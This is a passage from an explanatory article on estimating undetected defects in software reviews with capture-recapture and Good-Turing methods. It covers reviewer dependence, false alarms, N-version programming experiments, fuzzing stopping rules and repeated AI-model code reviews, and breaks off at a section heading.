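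With the 57% target, Chapman's formula led to better decisions than never reinspecting in 39 of the 48 conditions. But decisions based on the formula were correct less than 70% of the time in 40 conditions. In the other eight, the reviewers usually met the target, so never reinspecting would have been correct at least as often.

Chapman's formula did worst when a document had a few easy defects and many hard ones. In one condition, each reviewer had a 72% chance of finding each of 10 easy defects and an 8% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. Together the reviewers found about 41% of the defects, so the document needed another inspection. But the formula typically gave an estimate of 14 defects instead of 30, and it led to the correct decision in only 19 of 1,000 simulated inspections.

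El-Emam and Laitenberger acknowledged that their results were not fully satisfying. When the reviewers had missed too many defects, the formula often led to the right decision only because its estimates varied so widely that some happened to be high enough. They recommended the formula as a starting point for better methods.

### Larger groups and real projects

The 2004 review by Ahrefors and colleagues found that most of the basic theory came from biostatistics. Software researchers' agreement in favour of the jackknife is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 1997, 1998 and 2000 studies by Briand and colleagues all used the same NASA inspections. However, Thelin and colleagues replicated an earlier study with data from two newer experiments.

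*The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) contradicted this recommendation. It used data from 73 reviewers, many more than in any of the NASA groups, and found that estimators based on coverage suited inspections better than the jackknife. It also examined how many reviewers are needed to bring the estimate within 5% to 20% of the true number of defects.

In the earlier NASA data, the coverage estimator also had a lower average error per document with four reviewers, at 17% compared with 24% for the jackknife. The difference was not statistically significant, and the coverage estimator sometimes gave extreme overestimates, so Briand and colleagues preferred the jackknife. They also cited biology simulations that support using the coverage estimator only when there is plenty of data or when the animals differ greatly in how easy they are to catch. A study with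 73 reviewers has far more data than an ordinary inspection, so its result does not establish which estimator a team of four should use.

The 2004 review also described an inspection process to support the use of the estimates in real projects, where experience was still scarce. At certain points in the process, a team would consult the estimates before deciding what to do next. El-Emam and Laitenberger saw signs of growing adoption in telecommunications projects that used capture-recapture and a German insurance company that used the detection profile method. However, a company that uses an estimate can't learn how accurate it was unless it also tracks the defects found later.

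Most accuracy studies avoided that problem by using defects that the researchers knew in advance. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argued that the models also need testing on defects nobody has planted or catalogued beforehand. They used requirements documents that students in a university project course wrote and later built software from. This is closer to real development, but as with Fagan's program at Aetna, the total can include only the defects that somebody eventually found.

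## Shared blind spots, unfindable defects and false alarms

Most estimates in the NASA study were too low, probably because some defects were harder to find than others and the reviewers tended to miss the same ones. Other errors make an estimate too high. The example of reviewers A and B can show how large each error may be. They found 12 and 10 defects, with 6 in common, which gave an estimate of 20 defects, 4 of them undetected.

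### Reviewers with the same blind spots

The estimate of 4 undetected defects assumes that B was equally likely to find a defect whether or not A had found it. Suppose A and B took the same course and use the same checklist, and that B's odds of finding a defect are twice as high for one that A found as for one that A missed. B found half of the defects on A's list, so B would have found only a third of those that A missed. The 4 defects that only B found would be that third, so A missed 12 defects, neither inspector found 8, and the true total is 24. The table shows how the true total changes with the strength of this dependence while the estimated total stays at 20.

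| B's odds for defects A found, compared with those A missed | Undetected defects | True total | Relative error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 2 | 18 | +11% |
| The same | 4 | 20 | 0% |
| Twice as high | 8 | 24 | −17% |
| Five times as high | 20 | 36 | −44% |

The two lists are identical in every row, so A and B cannot tell from their findings which row applies. The last row is not extreme, because in the earlier document with 10 easy and 20 hard defects, the odds differed by a factor of about nine even though the reviewers worked separately.

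The first row describes reviewers who look for different things. Takamatsu and colleagues give an example from their earlier work, in which two programs extracted citations from mathematics textbooks. One searched for theorem labels and the other for theorem names. An author who cites a theorem by its label doesn't need to name it too, so the second program found only 21.4% of the citations that the first had found. This low overlap and false matches both made the estimated total too high, and the researchers treated it only as a rough guide.

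A third reviewer can reveal some of the dependence. Suppose C finds 11 defects: 4 of the 6 that A and B share, 2 that only A had found, 2 that only B had found, and 3 new ones. The three reviewers have found 19 defects, so if the estimate of 20 from A and B's lists was right, only one is left. But within C's list, the odds that B found a defect are 4 to 2 if A found it and 2 to 3 if A missed it, so they are three times as high when A found it. If the same ratio holds for the defects that C missed, 12 remain undetected and the total is 31.

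That "if" is another assumption. C's list shows how A and B depend on each other among the defects C found, but nobody has a list of the defects C missed. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that an analyst can assume any value for the dependence between A and B among those missed defects without restricting what the lists may contain, so a wrong value will fit the findings as well as the right one. Adding reviewers weakens the assumption but never removes it.

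### Twenty-seven programs written separately

The best-known test of whether people who work apart make independent mistakes comes from N-version programming. Several programmers or teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The vote helps only when most versions are right, just as a second reviewer helps only with defects that the first one missed.

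In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that they would not filter out faults the programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

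The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Programs by students at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One of the Virginia programs failed on 71 inputs, and two of the California programs failed on all 71.

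The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One occurred in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180 degrees.

The students' common training may be only part of the explanation. The statistical test assumed that every input was equally likely to make a given program fail, but some inputs were probably harder than others. When the researchers asked the programmers which parts of the problem had caused the most trouble, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Like the railway inspections, the experiment therefore cannot separate heterogeneity from dependence, both of which make a capture-recapture estimate too low.

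The size of the effect does not carry over to inspections. These programs failed so rarely that their failures could coincide ten times as often as expected. If inspector A misses 40% of a document's defects and inspector B misses 50%, they would both miss 20% by chance, and they cannot both miss more than 40%, which is only twice the chance rate.

### The dispute over the experiment

Nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually on too small a problem, that 200 tests were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis and Lyu also cited a UCLA study of six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

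Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA papers reported no test of whether failures coincided. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. As for quality, the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, and the average failure rate of 0.07% was lower than in any UCLA experiment that published one. A scientific programmer with more than ten years' experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student with none.

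The strongest support came from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs from one specification. Its researchers reached the same conclusion in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991), whose co-authors included both Knight and one of the critics, Kelly. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* and argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

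Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs drew a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

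Using different models helps. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. A vote among three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when different models had written the programs, and less than 30% when the same model had written them all.

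Even partial independence makes voting worthwhile. In the study by Ron and colleagues, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. Similarly, an extra reviewer who shares most of the others' blind spots will still find some new defects. Dependence is a bigger problem for the estimate of remaining defects, because the estimate varies with the strength of the dependence, which the reviewers' defect lists do not show.

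### Different totals that fit the same findings

Suppose the specification that A and B read also contains ten defects that neither could ever find, because neither knows the relevant banking rule. Both lists stay the same and the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30. Adding reviewers who also don't know the rule would not change this. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, notes that biologists usually dismiss such cases by saying they are estimating only the observable part of the population. This answer doesn't help a bank, whose customers may run into the other ten defects.

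Defects that are merely hard to find cause a similar problem. Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, concluded that when detection probabilities vary, the total is not identifiable without further conditions. That is, two different totals can produce the same pattern of findings, so even unlimited data of that kind would not show which is right. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can be indistinguishable from such data yet imply very different totals.

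Excluding the nearly invisible members of the population does not solve the problem. In one of Link's examples, biologists take six samples, and every animal has at least a 5% chance of appearing in one or more of them. Two different distributions of detection probability then produce exactly the same proportions of animals seen once, twice and so on. For every 100 animals seen, one distribution implies 15 unseen and the other 22.

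In *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (2006), Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini replied that the problem disappears if the analyst knows the general form of the spread. Four reviewers are enough to identify the total if the defects fall into two groups, each with its own detection probability, and three are enough if the spread follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. But the analyst must choose the form in advance, and Link's response, printed with their paper, gives an example in which both forms fit perfectly.

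In terms of an inspection, suppose four reviewers find 65 defects. One reviewer found each of 28 defects, two found each of 18, three found each of 12, and all four found the remaining 7. On average, either of these documents would produce exactly those counts:

| | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probabilities | 25% for three quarters of the defects, 75% for the rest | A beta distribution, with more than a quarter of the defects below 5% |
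| Total defects | 85 | 128 |
| Undetected defects | 20 | 63 |

An estimator that uses these counts must give the same answer for both documents, so its estimate will be wrong for at least one. The first-order jackknife gives 86, the second-order jackknife 94, and Chao's formula 81. All three are fairly close for the first document and far too low for the second.

Holzmann and colleagues had suggested that analysts who do not want to choose a form might prefer methods such as the jackknife. Link objected that the jackknife also relies on an assumption about how the number of undetected members falls as the number of samples grows, and that few analysts could say which populations satisfy it. Populations made up of a few groups, like the defects in the first document, do not satisfy it.

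Estimating a lower bound on the number of defects requires fewer assumptions than estimating the number itself. In *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, Farcomeni and Tardella (2012) defended a different way of fitting the model that makes its parameters identifiable, but they also showed that the resulting estimates of the undetected share converge to the highest lower bound the data can support. Chao's figure of 81 is also a lower bound, and it is correct for both documents.

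Link advised finding out why some individuals are harder to detect and accounting for those reasons. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes this as one of two main approaches; the other is to collect more lists and make an assumption about their dependence. An inspection team could estimate the number of contradictions and the number of omissions separately. This would work only if the defects within each category were about equally easy to find, and some omissions are probably harder to find than others.

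### Why omissions are especially exposed

Nothing on the page marks an omission, so whether a reviewer finds it depends on what they know or what the checklist covers. If the reviewers have similar knowledge and use the same checklist, they may all have no chance of finding an omission outside both.

A good checklist can make the estimate more misleading. Suppose a document has 20 omissions, and the checklist covers 10 of them. Each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding each omission on the checklist and no chance of finding the others. On average, each reviewer finds 8 omissions and 6.4 are found by both, which gives an estimate of 10 in total. Together the reviewers find 9.6 different omissions, so they appear to have found almost all of them, but they have missed more than half.

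The shared mistakes in programs support the same conclusion. Some students omitted the 180-degree case, and a reader who also thought only of 0 degrees would have seen nothing wrong with their code.

The practical remedy is to involve someone with different knowledge, such as a bank clerk who deals with jammed cash machines. The clerk would probably find defects that the other reviewers cannot, but would also share fewer findings with them because they look for different things. Either effect could raise the estimate, and the counts cannot be used to separate them.

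### Unmatched entries and false alarms

Errors in the lists usually raise the estimate. Failing to match one of A and B's six shared defects raised their estimate from 20 to 24. Failing to match two reduces the overlap to 4 and raises the estimate to 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. That leaves 12 defects apparently undetected instead of 4.

Wildlife biologists have the same difficulty when they identify animals from both photographs and DNA samples, because they may not know that two records belong to one animal (*A general framework for computation and estimation using the saddlepoint approximation*, 2026). *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to deaths in the Gaza conflict, includes the absence of identification errors among the four basic assumptions for two lists.

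False alarms have a similar effect. If A and B each report four false alarms, none of them shared, their lists grow to 16 and 14 findings but still have only 6 in common. The estimate becomes 16 × 14 / 6, or about 37. Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that are real, which is 75% for A and 71% for B. Unshared false alarms multiply the estimate by one over the product of the two precisions, here 1 / (0.75 × 0.71), or about 1.9.

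Reviewers who misunderstand the document in the same way may report the same false alarms. If A and B report the same four false alarms, the overlap rises to 10, and the estimated total is 16 × 14 / 10 = 22.4. That total is slightly too high, but the estimated number of undetected defects falls from 4 to 2.4, because the shared false alarms make the reviewers appear to agree more about the real defects than they do.

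### A comparison with a complete record

In an ordinary inspection, nobody has a complete list against which to measure these errors. Takamatsu and colleagues had one in their study of the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in the Lean language. The proof ran to about 175,000 files. After its release on 20 November 2026, about 200 volunteers began to shorten it, partly by deleting definitions and theorems that nothing else used. One change deleted eight definitions or theorems after a text search found no use for them in their own files. Six were in use, so the proof no longer compiled, and a second change restored them three minutes later.

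The index of the compiled proof was both the complete truth and the first list, and a text search supplied the second. Dividing the Lincoln-Petersen estimate by the truth therefore cancels the first count and leaves

estimate / truth = reported by the search / correctly reported = 1 / precision

For uses in other files, the simple search had a precision of 81.8%, so its estimate was 1.22 times the true number. A more careful search had a precision of 87.4%, and its estimate was 1.14 times the true number. The simple search found only 16% of the real uses and the careful search found 45%, but missing real uses does not change the estimate if precision stays the same, because the search's list and the overlap shrink in proportion.

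The researchers stress that this relationship is an algebraic identity, and that their new finding is how imprecise a sensible search can be. They recommend checking a random sample of matches and reporting the precision with any estimate. An inspection team could do the same by asking the document's author to check a sample of the findings.

The comparison cannot show how dependence between the lists would affect the estimate, because one list is complete and no use can be missing from both. Two text searches would both miss the uses that Lean creates only when it compiles the proof and that have no name in the text, which is another form of the omission problem. The more careful search missed 40,949 of the 74,660 uses in other files, but the researchers do not know how many of the missed uses were impossible to find in the text. They left a test with two text searches for later work.

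### When opposite errors cancel

Blind spots lower the estimate and false alarms raise it, so together they can produce an accurate total by accident. Suppose A and B's document contains 36 defects, as in the last row of the first table, and each reviewer adds four unshared false alarms. The estimated total is then about 37. But this counts the eight false alarms as defects already found, so the estimate of undetected defects, which is the figure the team needs, is 13 instead of 20.

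If the author then strikes out the false alarms, the data improve but the estimate falls to 20, which is 44% too low. We also have no reason to expect the errors to cancel out next time, because the number of false alarms depends on how readily reviewers report doubtful points, while the blind spots depend on what reviewers know. A new reviewer or a stricter reporting rule could change one without the other.

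The NASA study removed most of the upward errors by counting only known defects and having two people match the lists. A company that uses its reviewers' raw lists might get higher estimates that look more accurate, but it would not know how much of the difference came from false alarms. Checking the findings and matches first is still better, even if it moves the estimate further from the truth. Apart from chance, the remaining errors will then mostly push the estimate down, so the team can treat it as a minimum unless the reviewers were looking for different things.

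## Deciding whether another review is worth doing

A team that treats its estimate as a minimum still has to decide whether to do another review. For that decision, the number of remaining defects may matter less than how many new defects another reviewer would find, or how likely a user is to encounter a remaining defect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that one defect everybody runs into when logging in can affect more people than ten in settings that hardly anyone opens.

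| Question | What the answer depends on | Answer for reviewers V to Z |
|---|---|---|
| How many defects remain? | Overlap, plus an assumption about defects nobody found | 1.6 to 10.7 |
| How many would a similar sixth reviewer find? | Mainly the number of singletons | About 1.6, probably slightly fewer |
| How likely is a user to meet one? | How often users run into each defect | Unknown, because no users took part |

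The figure 1.6 appears twice by coincidence. M0 implies that only 1.6 defects remain in total, whereas the second row suggests that the next reviewer alone would find about 1.6.

### Why the next reviewer is easier to predict

A defect that is almost impossible to find still counts toward the number remaining, but the next reviewer will almost certainly miss it. Uncertainty about how many such defects there are therefore has little effect on a forecast of what that reviewer will find.

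This helps with the two documents that would give identical results with four reviewers. A fifth reviewer would find about five new defects in either one, although far more remain in the second.

| | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected defects | 20 | 63 |
| New defects from one more reviewer | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| New defects from four more | 14 | 15 |
| New defects from twenty more | 20 | 34 |

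The forecasts separate only when the number of additional reviewers is large compared with the four who have already read the document.

Biologists have long faced the same choice. In the early 1940s, as Eriksson recounts, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R.A. Fisher how many new species a second trip would find. The standard estimator for a second trip as long as the first, called Good-Toulmin, adds the number of species seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. For the two documents, it predicts that four more reviewers would find 28 − 18 + 12 − 7 = 15 new defects, which is close to right for both. Eriksson warns that the estimator becomes too erratic to use for trips much longer than the first.

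### What the singletons show

To forecast a single reviewer's contribution, we can reuse the first step of the jackknife. Leaving out one of reviewers V to Z removed 8 / 5 = 1.6 defects on average, because that is how many each had found alone. If the sixth reviewer resembles the first five, the forecast is also about 1.6:

expected new defects = singletons / number of reviewers

This is the Good-Turing estimate. The statistician I.J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, who had worked on it while breaking Enigma codes. In its original form, each observation belongs to one species, and the formula estimates the probability that the next observation belongs to a new one. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) studied the version in which one observation can contain several items, as a reviewer's list does, in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*. The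 formula then estimates how many new items the next observation will contain, so the result can exceed 1.

The formula works even when some defects are much harder to find than others. If a defect has detection probability p, the chance that exactly one of k reviewers finds it is k × p × (1 − p)^(k−1), so its average contribution to singletons / k is p × (1 − p)^(k−1). The chance that all k reviewers miss it and the next one finds it is p × (1 − p)^k. This is the average contribution multiplied by 1 − p, which is close to 1 for the hard-to-find defects that make up most of those remaining.

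Since that factor is never more than 1, the estimate is slightly too high on average. It measures what the fifth reviewer added to the other four, and a sixth would usually add a little less. To bound the error, we can divide the number of defects that exactly two reviewers found by the number of pairs of reviewers, here 3 / 10, and subtract the result from the estimate. This gives 1.3, and the true expected gain lies, on average, between the original estimate and this lower one.

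For the document with 10 easy and 20 hard defects, the formula would give 1.3 on average for a sixth reviewer, and the correct figure is 1.2.

Five reviewers are still a very small sample. Ayed and colleagues' 95% interval, which makes no assumption about the detection probabilities, runs from 0 to about 14 new defects for V to Z. Even if the average is exactly 1.6, a sixth reviewer will find nothing new about one time in five. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) proposes a correction that moves the original, probability form of the estimate towards 50% when it rests on fragile evidence. In the paper's example, a language model answered one question 15 times and gave six different answers, three of them only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new answer was 20%, the corrected estimate was 20.4%, and the researchers set the true figure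 at 21%. One singleton more or fewer would have changed the original estimate by almost seven percentage points, compared with the correction's 0.4.

### A different kind of reviewer

In the derivation, p is the chance that another reviewer of the same kind as the first five finds the defect. A defect that none of those five could have found adds nothing to the singletons or to the forecast, even if it would be obvious to someone else.

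Suppose five reviewers inspect the earlier document with 20 omissions, using the checklist that covers 10 of them, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each omission it covers. They will nearly always find all 10, with almost no singletons, so the forecast of new omissions for a sixth reviewer with the same checklist will be close to zero, which is correct. But a reviewer with the same 80% chance and a checklist covering the other 10 omissions would find 8 new ones on average.

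A low forecast of new defects is a reason to stop adding similar reviewers, but not necessarily a reason to stop reviewing. Ayed and colleagues similarly recommend that surveys in general switch to other places or methods when another sample is no longer worth the effort.

### Stopping an automated test

Good-Turing estimates are better suited to fuzzing, which runs the software under test on millions of automatically generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery*, treats each input as a captured animal and each path through the code as a species. A path that only one input has followed is a singleton, and the number of singletons divided by the number of inputs is the estimated chance that the next input follows a new path.

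Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs there were 447 singletons, which implies one new path for every 142,000 inputs, or about every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs there were 95 singletons, which implies one new path every 15 minutes. The fuzzer's display showed only how long ago it had found the last new path. That was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second, so discoveries appeared to be speeding up when they had slowed tenfold.

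If no input has crashed the program, any input that would crash it must follow an undiscovered path. The next input is therefore no more likely to cause a crash than to follow a new path, and the chance of a new path here is less than one in a million. But a fuzzer produces inputs so quickly that another 12 hours at that rate would reveal about 46 new paths, and the program might crash on any of them.

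The guarantee also covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reached new code and vary them, so later inputs differ from earlier ones. *STADS* reports that this distorted the estimates most in the first hours. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a later study of such fuzzers that found existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk.

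Totals were hard to estimate in fuzzing too. For libxml2, which reads XML files, Böhme's results after 48 hours implied a total of about 9,900 paths, but by 800 hours the fuzzer had found an average of 10,846. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, note that nobody can check such totals directly because the amount of reachable code in a large real program is unknown. They proposed testing 12 estimators, including the jackknife and Chao's, on artificial programs built with a known amount of reachable code.

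### The chance that a user meets a defect

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the same formula to reports from beta testers, who use a program before its general release, because neither fuzzers nor reviewers resemble typical users. They count the defects that appear only once in n reports, call that number s, and use s / n as an upper bound on the chance that a user meets an unreported defect. The formula needs no estimate of how many defects exist or how people use the program, because the reports already reflect how often users meet each defect.

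They tested it on simulated programs. In one, 20 defects were equally likely to turn up in each report. With 25 reports, the estimate s / n averaged 29.3%, while the true risk averaged 27.7%. The estimate was too high on average at every sample size until both figures were practically zero.

However, this "upper bound" can be lower than the true risk. With 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk in only 53% of the samples, and with 100 reports in 89%. A developer who relies on one set of 25 reports therefore has almost an even chance of underestimating the risk. The paper suggests adding a margin for sampling error, using bounds that other statisticians have derived.

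The estimate also depends on whether n counts reports or testers. Suppose 1,000 testers send 50 reports, and 5 defects are each reported only once. Then 5 / 50 = 10% estimates the chance that the next report describes a new defect. The chance that the next user meets a new defect is closer to 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%. In the simulation, every observation was an encounter with a defect, so these two chances were the same.

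The method requires a record of every encounter with a defect, such as automatic crash reports. It would fail on a public bug tracker, where people often file a defect only once even if many users have met it, so nearly every defect looks like a singleton. The method also assumes that the testers behave like the eventual users and that the program doesn't change. For example, if a common crash keeps everyone out of the export screen, any defects in that screen are harmless for now, and the bound correctly excludes them. Once the developers fix the crash, users will reach code that nobody has tested, and the old reports no longer apply.

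### A rule for reinspection

Ayed and colleagues suggest stopping when the expected value of new finds no longer exceeds the cost of another sample. Suppose a sixth review of V to Z's document would take 12 hours. If it finds 1.6 new defects on average, it saves time overall when a missed defect causes an average of more than 7.5 hours of later work, counting those that testing would catch with little effort. With the 0.6 new defects that M0 predicts, the break-even point is 20 hours. The team should do the review whichever estimate is right if a missed defect typically causes 50 hours of work, and skip it if the figure is 5 hours.

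This comparison doesn't show whether the document is good enough to use. Deciding that requires a limit on the remaining defects. El Emam and colleagues recommend setting the limit as a defect density or as a minimum share of defects found, because a fixed number doesn't account for differences between documents. For example, five remaining defects may be acceptable in 600 lines of code but not in 50.

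Suppose the organisation requires its reviewers to find 80% of the defects. Reviewers V to Z found 17, which is 91% of M0's estimate of 18.6 but only 63% of the second-order jackknife's estimate of 26.9, so the document passes under M0 and fails under the jackknife. If M0 is right, an extra review wastes up to 12 hours, but if the jackknife is right, passing the document leaves about ten defects for testers or customers to find. When defects are expensive, the team should use the higher estimate.

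An underestimate is also more serious than its relative error suggests, because the number of undetected defects is what matters once the known ones have been repaired. If a document has 20 defects and the reviewers find 15, an estimate of 17 is only 15% too low, but it puts the number of undetected defects at 2 instead of 5, which is 60% too low.

Most errors in the NASA study were in this direction, so a document that passes the limit may still need more work, and one that fails probably does. If a document fails but the singletons suggest that another similar reviewer would find little, the team should look for a reviewer with different knowledge.

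### The reviewers' own judgement

A team can apply the same limits to an estimate based on a reviewer's own guess. It needs only one member's guess, because it can subtract all the defects its members found from the estimated total.

Such guesses had a median relative error of zero in the Bosch study. The developers there first received training, then worked alone with a checklist of 27 questions. El Emam and colleagues had asked for planted defects typical of those found in testing, and they added any real defects that the developers noticed. There were few false alarms.

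They then checked whether the guesses would have led to the right decision about reinspection. With lenient limits, the guesses did no better than never reinspecting, which was nearly always correct. With strict limits, the guesses did far better than never reinspecting, which was then nearly always wrong. Always reinspecting would also have done well with strict limits, but the study did not compare the guesses with that policy.

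It also didn't compare the guesses with capture-recapture on the same modules, so it cannot show which is more accurate. Blind spots can cause errors in both methods, since a reviewer who doesn't know a banking rule has no reason to lower the guess to account for it.

Guesses are also easier to manipulate. El Emam and colleagues warn that a team behind schedule may exaggerate how much it found, and they suggest holding reviewers accountable for their estimates. They recommend guesses as a starting point for organisations that have no other method, and as an input to statistical models that can combine prior opinion with the reviewers' defect lists.

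## AI models as the independent reviewers

Each team in the railway study needed 36 person-hours to inspect a 22-page document. An AI model can review a short item in seconds. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve models whether small hardware modules met their specifications, and a typical answer took 2 to 12 seconds, depending on the model. If a model starts each review in a new session, it has no access to the other reviews, so every review produces a separate list of defects, as capture-recapture requires.

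An organisation can run one model several times, run several models from the same developer, or combine models from different developers. Repeated runs of one model differ only because text generation is partly random, so they should miss nearly the same kinds of defects. Models from one developer probably share some training data and methods. Models from different developers share less, but researchers have to measure how much less.

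### Eight readings of the same program

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured repeated reading on programs whose defects were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two short Python programs for each of 540 problems. Each problem came with some visible tests and a larger hidden set. Dong called a program defective if it passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and correct if it passed both. The study used all 110 defective programs and a random 150 of the 910 correct ones.

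The main reviewer was GPT-5.6 Terra, which was given the problem, the visible tests and the program. A program counted as flagged in a reading if the reviewer reported at least one finding serious enough to block it. The table shows union recall, with each defective program counted as one defect, and the share of correct programs flagged in at least one reading.

| Reviewer | Readings | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
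|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with one added instruction | 8 | 60.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Terra, Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5 together | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |

If every defective program had the same 10.7% chance of a flag at each reading, eight independent readings would have flagged 1 − 0.893^8, or about 60%, of them. The actual readings flagged half as many. The human teams on the railway document fell short in the same way, but nobody could tell whether the cause was heterogeneity or dependence. Here, each reading was a new run of the same model with the same instructions, and no run could affect another. The shortfall must therefore come from heterogeneity, meaning that Terra had a fair chance of flagging some programs and almost none of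 flagging others.

Terra flagged 33 defective programs across eight readings, 17 of them in only one reading. Dividing those 17 by the eight readings, as in the Good-Turing estimate, suggests that a ninth reading would flag about two defective programs that the first eight had missed.

A reviewer can flag a defective program without understanding the problem. Dong kept the full text of the findings from one reading, in which the reviewer commented on 9 of the 110 defective programs and described the actual failure in 5 to 7 of them, depending on how one combines the judgements of two raters.

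Repeated readings also add nothing if the model gives the same answer every time. Dong's system ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Haiku's verdict changed between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective programs, and its union recall rose by 1.8 points from one reading to eight. Sonnet's recall was very low partly because it rarely classed its findings as blocking. When all findings are counted, not just blocking ones, its eight readings flagged 59.1% of the defective programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for Terra. A recall figure therefore means little without the decision rule and false-alarm rate behind it.

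### More models or better instructions

Pooling all twenty readings by Terra, Astra and Haiku raised union recall to 48.2%, from 30.0%, 32.7% and 17.3% respectively for each model alone. If their misses had been independent, the models would together have missed 39% (0.700 × 0.673 × 0.827) and flagged 61%. The models come from only two developers, so this does not test the widest possible mix.

Dong got a larger gain from one sentence telling the reviewer to find what the visible tests do not cover. With it, Terra's eight readings flagged 60.9% of the defective programs and 36.7% of the correct ones, and the second figure was almost the same as for the pooled models. The sentence also raised Sonnet's union recall at four readings by 20.9 points, while its flags on correct programs rose by 8.0 points. This recalls the discarded Technion experiment, whose instructor had not mentioned missing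 information.

More flags did not clearly lead to better programs. When a model revised the programs once in response to one reading, the added sentence raised the share that passed the hidden tests by 5.4 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

### The programs that no reading flagged

Dong eventually collected forty readings from six reviewer set-ups, including Terra with the added sentence. Of the 110 defective programs, 32 were never flagged. Two AI models then judged whether the problem description determined the result the hidden tests expected, and for 25 of the 32 they agreed that it did not. A description might, for example, ask for the largest number in a list without saying what to return if the list is empty, so a program could fail the hidden tests only because it handles an empty list differently from what they expect.

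Low recall on such programs is partly a fault of the benchmark. Reviewers who do not know the bank's rule face the same problem, because they cannot discover an unwritten requirement by rereading.

Dong had a model look at the inputs on which some of the missed programs failed, guess the missing rule and add it to the description. The reviewer then correctly diagnosed 9 of 32 programs, compared with none using the original description and none when the added text was merely the same length. The guessed rule contradicted the hidden tests for the other 23 programs, but for none of these nine. The nine programs came from only five problems, however, and a statistical test that allows for this cannot quite rule out chance.

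The two raters rated the descriptions of 68 of the 110 defective programs as open, and at least one of the forty readings flagged 43 of those 68, so an open description did not make a miss inevitable. The ratings are uncertain, because no human checked them and one of the raters was the AI agent that had run the study. A program with a 5% chance of being flagged at each reading would also go unflagged in all forty 13% of the time.

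### Eight model versions on a real project

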